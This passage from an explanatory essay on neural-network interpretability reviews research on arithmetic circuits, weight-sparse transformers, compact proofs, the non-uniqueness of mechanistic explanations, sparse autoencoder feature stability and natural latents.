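| Score when each step is two-sevenths | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours with one circle, but 1.60 higher with two. A second circle matters much more for 113 numbers, because on a single circle the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that used five circles. It performed no worse when they removed everything in its calculation that belonged to any circle other than those five.

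Ayonrinde and Jaburi give this as an example of an explanation that is faithful in their sense. The example also shows how structure can arise in training. The training procedure penalised large weights, and adding on circles needs less weight than storing thousands of answers, so the memorised answers gradually disappeared. But the network was tiny and learned only one exactly regular task.

### Arithmetic by many rules

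Large language models are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, and they learn arithmetic in the process. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four of these models complete prompts such as "226 – 68 =". To find the important parts of a model, they ran it on one prompt, replaced the activations of a single part with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the answer shifted. They then fixed all but the important parts at their average activations. On a scale where 0 is a model with every part fixed and 1 is the intact model, Llama3-8B scored 0.96 with only its important parts left unfixed. This score measures behavioural faithfulness, since it concerns only outputs.

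They also looked inside Llama3-8B and found that, in the later half of the model, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to do most of the arithmetic. The researchers could state a rule that described 91 per cent of these neurons. One neuron, for example, is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third those of numbers between 130 and 165. Then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and think the models neither memorise sums nor follow one general method.

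The researchers tested whether the rules matter by disabling them. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on sums that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. It fell less on other sums. The damage was partial because several unrelated rules contribute to each answer. When the model got a sum wrong, it usually had relevant neurons, but their combined effect boosted the right answer too little. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, so some of the tidiness may come from their choice.

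Subtraction is extremely regular and these models do it well, so it is where we would most expect to find one neat mechanism. Yet Nikankin and colleagues extracted an explanation that is a list of thousands of small rules. That list is still far shorter than a table of every sum up to 1,000, so the models have captured some of the regularity of arithmetic, though apparently in pieces.

Later work found more unity in some places. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds six and eight to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting round a circle of 12. It uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one part of one layer, for months and for other tasks that involve addition. Separate groups of these neurons calculate the sum on circles of different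 sizes, such as 2, 5 or 10.

That looks much more like the method that Nanda and colleagues found, and it is a good reason not to treat "bag of heuristics" as the final description of these models. But this single mechanism for addition still consists of several parallel calculations. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that each is ambiguous alone. The group with a period of 10, for example, can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, and only the combination determines the answer.

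*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether Llama-3 models use the same neurons for a sum written in symbols, in Python code or as a word problem. A small set of neurons was important in all three forms. When a model solved a sum in one form but failed in another, the researchers copied the activations of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit for every form and that the circuit is sometimes in the wrong state. But the copied activations may already contain the answer, so the experiment is better evidence that the model uses these neurons' output in the same way in every form than that it calculates the answer in the same way.

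Structure of this sort can also hold for only a limited range of inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) examined a small Llama model after extra training on arithmetic. The last digit of each number being added was easy to read from the model's activations, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. Even when the representation improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits, whereas a child who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length. Researchers explaining such a model therefore have to say which inputs their explanation holds for, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires.

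### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce practically identical pictures of a skull. Each network receives the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so running it for every position produces the whole picture. The researchers could also draw each neuron's output across all positions as a picture.

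One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation, with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues made the other by taking a network with the same layout, giving it random weights and training it in the usual way to copy the skull.

In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the conventionally trained network, nothing is symmetric until the final output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that make no sense. Kumar and colleagues call its representation *fractured*, because separate pieces do a job that one could do, and *entangled*, because changing one piece disturbs others that should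 be unrelated. They compare it to badly written software full of copied code.

A question such as why the left side of the skull resembles the right can therefore have a different kind of answer in each network. The Picbreeder network's internal calculations explain the resemblance, because one mechanism draws both sides. In the trained network, the two sides match because the target picture was symmetric. Nothing inside that network makes them match, so in that sense the match is a coincidence there.

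This is a limited problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, because their argument concerns only networks that generalise. The trained network saw every pixel of the skull, so nobody tested it on anything new. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. They cite GPT-3, an older model, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. These errors are weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because a single mechanism can fail when it receives the wrong input. Kumar and colleagues present their idea as a hypothesis and don't claim that conventional training must always produce such disorder.

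Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference has practical consequences. Their simplest case is the function *y* = |*x*|, which turns negative numbers positive. A network can calculate it as

*y* = *k* × (*x* with negatives replaced by zero + −*x* with negatives replaced by zero),

with *k* equal to 1. If someone retrains only *k*, using only positive values of *x*, until the slope is 1.2, the network will also give 3.6 when *x* is −3. The change carries over to inputs that the retraining never included, because one weight controls both sides. In a typical network trained from scratch, no single weight does this, and adjusting the right side tends to corrupt the left.

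Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks towards a variation and back on part of their range, then measured the errors on the rest. Networks with a unified representation forgot substantially less than conventionally trained ones, so fracture affects more than how a network's diagram looks. The advantage depended on the variation suiting the network's existing structure, and a large enough change in slope could break even a well-organised network. The unified networks were also either built by hand or taken from Picbreeder, a website where people's choices produced them, and nobody builds language models in either way.

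### Training for simpler circuits

Engineers can instead alter the training to make tidy structure more likely. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

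The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when everything else was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. When the researchers disabled only the few parts in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

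One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. Near the start, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, which determines the closing mark.

A different circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among ten pieces of text give an average of 0.2, but among a hundred they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on very long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than any match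 on the original task, because it covered cases the researchers hadn't used to find the explanation.

It also hints that ordinary models may contain similar structure in a less readable form. Many researchers suspect that ordinary networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which they call superposition. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, along with maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. In text that opened with a double quotation mark, they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation-mark type to the value for a single mark and translated this change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that activity represents a property only if it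 carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make the network misrepresent the property. The quotation-mark signal seems to meet all three conditions.

These results come from very small models, and the researchers chose the circuits they studied most closely because they looked simple. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems, and they found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining weights in sparse models could be explained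 one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models. So engineers can train a network to have a structure that people can describe, using much more computation, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a structure.

### How long an explanation has to be

Researchers can measure how much structure they have found in a network by using it in a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to pick the largest of several numbers and tried to prove that the networks would usually be right. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the network on every one of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works. A proof that the network is right at least 0 per cent of the time can be very short, but it is useless because the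 same is true of any network.

Knowing how the network works makes better compromises possible. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. Knowing this, one can check how much more the network attends to the larger number in each of only a few thousand pairs, and then derive a minimum accuracy for all 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave stronger guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such proofs a promising way to judge explanations, because simple, accurate explanations do better under this test.

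The main obstacle was noise, the small irregular numbers that remain after researchers have described the tidy part of a network's weights. Suppose there are a thousand of these numbers, and each can shift a score up or down by 0.01. If they are unrelated, together they will typically shift the score by about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all shift it the same way, by a total of 10. Ruling this out generally requires going through the numbers in detail, which makes the proof long again. A short proof with a strong guarantee is therefore excellent evidence that a network has structure and that researchers have found it. The lack of a short proof is much weaker evidence against structure, since the noise may be harmless even when nobody can prove it briefly.

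The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, wants a kind of reason weaker than proof. In 2025, its researcher Eric Neyman presented a conjecture inspired by the mathematician Timothy Gowers's remark that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The conjecture concerns logic circuits that map strings of 3*n* bits to strings of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output.

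Take *n* = 10. About a million of the possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have roughly one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such cases. A circuit that has *none* is astonishing. For large *n*, nobody could check all the inputs to find out. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking procedure which accepts a circuit only when it comes with a suitable hint of moderate length. Every circuit with the astonishing property has a hint that passes, but 99 per cent of random circuits have none. (Formally, the hint's length and the checking time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.)

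The hint doesn't have to prove that the circuit has the property, since the procedure may also accept a few circuits that lack it. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with the property has a compact hint that a computer can check. That would give some grounds for hoping that a network's remarkable success always has a reason in its weights. But people might still be unable to find or understand the hint, and a result about one property of logic circuits might not extend to trained networks. If the conjecture is false, some astonishing facts about even simple systems have no compact reason of this kind.

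### Explaining the training instead

A trained network succeeds at least partly because somebody trained it, and that reason doesn't depend on any conjecture. In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggested looking for the explanation in the training. A program of fewer than a hundred lines can learn to recognise objects, but the network it produces has millions of weights, which reflect countless details of the training pictures. Lillicrap and Kording argued that such networks are far easier to understand through their objective, data and learning rule than through their weights. They thought the same might be true of brains, and that neuroscientists should pay more attention to how brains learn and develop.

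The training data may be enormous, but this explanation is still short if we take the data as given, like the angles of the light in the Snell's law example. Explanations of this kind also meet Woodward's standard, because researchers can change the training and see what happens. Zhang and colleagues did this when they replaced the true labels with random ones. The labels explain why one network could recognise new frogs and the other couldn't, and nobody had to examine the weights to find this out.

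The approach works less well for questions about *how* a network does something. Nanda and colleagues chose their network's objective, data and learning rule, but they had to study its weights and activations to learn that it added numbers by rotating around circles. This method was much simpler than Lillicrap and Kording's view would suggest. Similarly, the failure on long lists came from how the bracket circuit takes an average. Someone who knew only that the model had trained on Python code would have had little reason to predict that failure.

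Which explanation is better depends on what we are comparing. If one network can do arithmetic and another can't, their training may explain the difference. If the same network gets one sum right and a different sum wrong, its training was the same for both, so the difference must lie in the sums and in what the network does with them. The target picture explains why the two sides of the conventionally trained skull match. To find out why changing one weight twists the jaw, we have to look inside the network, and there may be no short explanation.

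## Whether a network has one correct mechanistic account

Researchers who look inside a network may also find too many explanations. In 2023 and 2024, two teams studied networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that each team's account appeared valid, but the two mechanisms are inconsistent. One team may have made a mistake, but several incompatible accounts of the same network may also be able to pass the usual tests.

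Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether a network has one correct mechanistic account, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. The task was XOR ("exclusive or"). The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. Their main example has six neurons between the inputs and the output, in two layers of three. Explaining it mechanistically means identifying which simpler logical steps it combines, such as "at least one input is 1", and which neurons carry out each step.

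### Circuits first or algorithms first

Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues listed the possible circuits in the network, ran each one with everything else deleted, and kept those that always answered correctly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit by counting some of its activations as 0 and the rest as 1. They accepted an interpretation if every neuron then followed a logical rule such as AND or OR.

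Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the activations, usually relying on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect on the algorithm's answer as changing that part has on the network's answer.

Researchers test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose the algorithm checks whether at least one of two inputs is 1 and whether at least one is 0, and answers 1 if both checks succeed. It answers 0 for (0, 0), where the check for a 1 fails, and for (1, 1), where the check for a 0 fails. Researchers then run the network on (0, 0), but give the neurons that supposedly check for a 1 the activations they had on (1, 1). In the algorithm, this swap would make both checks succeed, so the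 answer would be 1. If the network also answers 1, that is good evidence for the proposal, because the network answers 0 to both original inputs. The share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree is called the swap accuracy (in full, interchange intervention accuracy).

Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the XOR network. Neither strategy led to a single account:

| Question | Answers that passed perfectly |
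|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | 85 circuits |
| What does each neuron in a circuit do? | About 536 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the algorithms they tried |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 mappings for the two algorithms together |

The problem grew with the size of the network. Networks with two neurons in each of their two layers had a median of 38 interpretations and 8 mappings, while those with five neurons per layer had medians of 910,000 and 3,700. Every network that had an interpretation had more than one.

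### How many of these accounts are rivals

These numbers overstate the disagreement. In another of the XOR networks, one neuron is most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. The neuron computes "neither" if we count only its highest level of activity as a 1, and "not both" if we count the top two. A second neuron behaves similarly. In half of the 24 interpretations of one circuit, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in the other half they swap roles. But both readings follow from a fuller description, in which each neuron's activity falls as the number of 1s in the input rises. That description wasn't among the interpretations because Méloux and colleagues allowed only variables with two values.

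Other interpretations differ about what depends on what. Two of the 24 differ only in whether the final neuron depends on both of its inputs or just one. An experimenter could test this by changing only the disputed input and seeing whether the final neuron responds.

The 85 circuits are not all competing explanations either. A table with six legs might be able to stand on several different sets of four, but all six share the load. Similarly, a circuit that can compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed may perform only part of the computation in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter standard that also requires researchers to give a causal justification for whatever their explanation leaves out.

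Still, the choice of tests probably doesn't explain all of the ambiguity. The researchers found mappings for two algorithms, and these mappings passed every swap. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on more logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell between one task and four, then showed no clear further change. Perhaps a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for duplicates. Large language models have an enormous number of tasks but also an enormous number of neurons, so it's hard to guess which effect is stronger in them. Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models to show why it would.

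### Mappings that fit any algorithm

In the XOR experiments, each variable corresponded to particular neurons. In larger networks, information about one variable is often spread over many neurons, so researchers let a mapping first transform all the activations in a layer, then swap parts of the result, and then reverse the transformation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this transformation can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

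- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. All possible texts can be listed in this way.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

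Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input. A flexible enough mapping can therefore do the algorithm's computation itself, by looking up which input the network received, computing the algorithm's variables, and labelling the activations with their values. After a swap, it can choose activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer.

Something similar happens with a cipher whose key is as long as the message. The same nine random letters decode to "attack now" with one key and to "go home now" with another. A reader who has only the letters cannot tell which message the sender meant.

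Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice by training a second network to act as the mapping. They used several Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The mappings reached a swap accuracy of 100 per cent even in untrained models with random weights. These models don't satisfy the last assumption of the proof, so the problem also occurs in practice where the theorem doesn't apply.

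The usual way to restore some content is to allow only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues used mappings that can rotate or reflect the space of activations but not bend it, so each variable has its own directions in that space. Such a mapping can do much less calculation of its own than a flexible one. In the largest Pythia model they tested, linear mappings fitted the algorithm well only after the model had learned the task. Researchers can also use linear mappings to locate a variable in a network. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear mappings fitted two of the algorithms much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible mappings fitted almost perfectly in every layer.

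Restricting researchers to linear mappings makes sense only if networks represent variables as directions, and there is evidence that they represent some in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear mappings, they may miss how the network does something, but if they allow any mapping, a good fit is no evidence of how the network works. Even a linear mapping sometimes had higher swap accuracy than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the mapping had learned some of the task itself.

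Requiring mappings to work on new cases may be a better restriction. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with other names. A mapping that captured a real variable for the order of the names should have worked for any names. Deciding which mappings to allow is again the problem of choosing variables, and "grue" shows that no purely formal rule will solve it. But researchers can at least reject mappings that work only for the examples used to build them.

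### Features that depend on the starting point

In large models, researchers often don't have a particular algorithm in mind and begin by looking for features. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the model's activations. It turns each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each place on the list is a candidate feature with its own direction in the space of activations. For example, the autoencoder might rebuild one set of GPT-2's activations by adding together a few dozen of these directions from a dictionary of many thousands.

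Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would eventually list every feature in a model, which might let them check that it would never lie. That would require one correct list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether there is one by training two autoencoders on the same part of a Pythia model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They matched candidate features between the two autoencoders as closely as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the directions used to detect the feature were within about 45 degrees of each other, and so were the directions used to rebuild the activations. An angle of 45 degrees is close, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

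Only 42 per cent of the 32,768 candidate features were shared. For a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these looked meaningful, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

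The features found also depend on the dictionary's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary could be unique, complete and made of features that have no smaller parts. They compared a dictionary of 768 candidate features for GPT-2 with one of 1,536. The larger dictionary had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one. Adding features of this kind to the smaller dictionary generally made it better at rebuilding activations, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

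Larger dictionaries have the opposite fault, which is that they merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, such as "blue" and "square", and use two at a time. A larger one can have nine, such as "blue square", and use one at a time. Training rewards using fewer features at once, so it favours the nine combinations. To see whether this happens in real models, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, Germany, famous people and words that begin with a capital E.

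Later results have made the instability look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a candidate feature from one run reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42 per cent, because the model was different, the dictionary was half the size, and the test compared only the directions for rebuilding activations. About half of the features reappeared in nearly every run, and about a tenth in almost none. Removing these unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features often responded to superficial things such as punctuation or word fragments.

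The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of activation space. Any two perpendicular directions can describe a plane, and the plane has no property that singles out one pair. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but divided the plane differently each time. The researchers don't claim that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

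How many features are unstable also depends on the tool. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, though it rebuilt the activations less accurately. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable when the autoencoder could use 64 at a time, but almost none were when it could use 256. Given one stable and one unstable feature, statistics from a single run correctly predicted which was which 87 per cent of the time. So researchers may be able to identify the less trustworthy features without training dozens of autoencoders.

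### Different accounts for different questions

Scientists often use several models of one system, and some of these models conflict. Nuclear physicists treat a nucleus as a drop of liquid to explain why heavy nuclei can split. But they treat each particle as moving in its own orbit to explain why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 or 82, are unusually stable. Both models capture something that the outcome depends on, even though a nucleus isn't literally a drop.

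Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task. A small and a large dictionary may suit different explanations without either being wrong. A feature for Einstein may be the right one for explaining why a model continues "Albert" with "Einstein", but a feature for scientists would probably be better for explaining why it treats Einstein and Marie Curie alike in some sentence.

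This doesn't cover every case, since Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the level of detail the same. They mention Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions in different terms. Physicists can usually translate a problem from one formulation into the other, and no experiment favours either. But when two accounts of a network give the same job to different neurons, we can test them by disabling those neurons. If the network has two copies of the mechanism, both accounts are correct but incomplete, and if it has only one, at least one account is wrong.

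For many purposes, it doesn't matter which account is complete. An engineer who wants to change a model's answer can use any account that correctly predicts the effect of the change. Someone who wants to prove that a model never lies needs a complete account, because a missing mechanism might be one that produces lies.

### Choosing between accounts

One way to choose between explanations is by simplicity, of which Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish several kinds. One can count the things an explanation posits, measure its length as written, or measure the length of the shortest program that would generate it. An account in which three neurons follow complicated rules posits fewer things than one in which five neurons follow simple rules, but it may take longer to write down. A long table of numbers that all come from one formula is simple only by the last measure. Méloux and colleagues found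 that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation that describes a completely different mechanism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that any small change worsens the balance between accuracy and complexity. This criterion helps exclude accounts with arbitrary details, but it doesn't guarantee that only one account will qualify, because several different accounts could each be better than all of their slight variants.

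New predictions are usually more decisive. In 1818, Siméon Poisson pointed out that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow. He thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Researchers can run this kind of test on a network far more easily.

More work can also show that both rival accounts were incomplete. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues re-examined the networks that combine rearrangements and found structure that both accounts had missed. They used their fuller account to prove that many such networks are accurate.

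Agreement between runs can serve as an additional test for features. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often across many autoencoders. After some further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. This makes it a better list of features, though they don't claim it is the only correct one.

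### When there is no single division to find

A network may also lack the structure that a unique account needs. If changing one mechanism altered all the others, as in Mitchell's imaginary network of genes, there might be no fact about what each part does. If an autoencoder's results vary between training runs, that alone is poor evidence for this, because the fault may be in the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose point out that training an autoencoder can lead to many different solutions, all reasonably good.

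Comparing a trained network with a random one is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Language models could still write plausible descriptions of the features the autoencoders found, and these descriptions scored well on the usual automatic test. So the stability in the trained GPT-2 does seem to reflect something it learned, but a plausible description of a feature is very weak evidence that the network learned it.

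In the trained GPT-2, then, the lack of a unique division seems only partial. Traditional German dialects are similar. In the north of the Rhineland, people said *ik* for "I" and *maken* for "make", and further south they said *ich* and *machen*. But the two words changed at different places, so people in a strip of land in between said *ich* and *maken*. Linguists who divide the dialects by one word draw a different border from those who use the other, and neither border is the correct one. There is still a fact about which word each village used. The regions of activation space that recur from run to run may be a matter of fact in the same way, even where no list of individual features is uniquely correct. Showing that a model's answer depended on where the activations lay in such a region can be enough to explain why it gave that answer and not another, whichever directions we use to describe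 the region.

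## Whether networks use concepts that people can share

An explanation of a network could be correct and people might still be unable to understand it. For example, a chess program might prefer one plan to another because of a property of the position that no player has noticed and nobody can learn to recognise. How often this happens depends partly on the world outside the network. If predicting the world well requires keeping track of certain things, then networks that predict it well must share at least those concepts with us.

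### When two models must share a variable

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about when two models must share a concept. They imagine that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two things they can observe, but use different latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a model uses to account for observed ones. Each has a latent variable that fully accounts for any connection between the two observables. Alice doesn't know what Bob's variable is, but she wants to be certain that hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

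She can be certain of this if her variable meets two conditions, and only then:

- *Mediation*: once we know the variable's value, neither observable tells us anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out the variable's value from either observable alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their main example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. The two observables are the exact states of the molecules in two small regions at opposite ends. Each region contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature, and both give the same estimate. Once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing more about the motions of the molecules in one region from those in the other, because so many collisions take place between the two regions. So if Alice thinks in terms of temperature, she must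 be able to calculate it from Bob's variable, whether he uses the average energy of a molecule or a list of every molecule's speed in the left-hand region.

The proof starts by fixing Bob's variable at any value. The two regions are then independent, because his variable accounts for any connection between them. But the temperature we read from the left-hand region always equals the one we read from the right-hand region, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. So the temperature is constant for each value of Bob's variable, which means that it is a function of his variable.

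To see why Alice needs redundancy, suppose that Bob uses the complete state of the left-hand region as his latent variable. He can do this because someone who knows that state can't learn anything more about the right-hand region from the left-hand one. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's only if she can read it from the left-hand region alone. Bob could also have chosen the right-hand region, so she must be able to read it from that region alone too.

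Both conditions hold only approximately in the gas, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the effect of small errors in an example where Carol has a coin of unknown bias. She considers every chance of heads from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same again. The bias mediates between the two batches, because someone who knows it can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. The majority is nearly redundant, because both batches will have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair.

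By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias must then almost know the majority. Wentworth and Lorell measure "almost" in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin. Seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. Most of this comes from coins whose bias is within about three percentage points of a half. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves no more than about twice as much, 0.12 bits. (The actual figure is about 0.04.)

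The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse. If Carol knows only that most of the first batch were heads, the bias could be anything from about 50 to 100 per cent. The majority doesn't mediate either, because seeing 900 heads in the first batch would lead her to expect about 900 in the second, while knowing only that most were heads would not. So the majority isn't a natural latent. The bias comes much closer, because she can usually estimate it to within about three percentage points from 1,000 flips.

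Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some fact about the first observable always matches some fact about the second, and the observables are independent once we know that shared fact. The heights of fathers and their adult sons don't meet this condition. They are correlated, but we couldn't read anything informative about the source of the correlation with near certainty from either height alone. Alice might explain the correlation by genes and Bob by a mixture of genes and family diet, and the theorem wouldn't guarantee that either could translate the other's variable.

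Whether a natural latent exists therefore depends on the same kinds of independence as causal explanation. Wentworth and Lorell expect to find natural latents in systems where some quantities stay the same while everything else gets thoroughly mixed. In Simon's building, the average temperature of room A is one of these quantities. We can calculate it from the starting temperatures of the room's cubicles, or approximate it from their temperatures three hours later, and it accounts for almost all of the connection between the two sets of temperatures. If every cubicle exchanged heat equally with every other, the average for the whole building would still qualify, but the average for room A would not.

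The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two observables, so it doesn't help with someone who describes everything in terms like "grue". It also shows only that Alice's variable is *some* function of Bob's, and that function may be too complicated to use. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible enough mapping can fit an algorithm even to an untrained network, so finding a function between two sets of variables doesn't show that they represent the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which variables. They expect, but do not prove, that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the dependence between the observables.

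Two networks also never make exactly the same predictions. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) studied models whose hidden states change in response to inputs, and asked whether two models that behave nearly alike must have similar hidden states. The hidden states need not be similar if the models can use any kind, even for some very simple behaviour. Under certain conditions, they must be similar for the smallest models in two more restricted families. In one of these families, the last state, the input and the output determine each new state. Experiments have found signs of this structure in trained networks, but none has yet tested for the structure of the other family.

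### What different networks have in common

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. According to Cifuentes's summary, they suggested three causes. Larger networks can represent more solutions, so two large networks are more likely to share one. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for one. Training also favours simple solutions.

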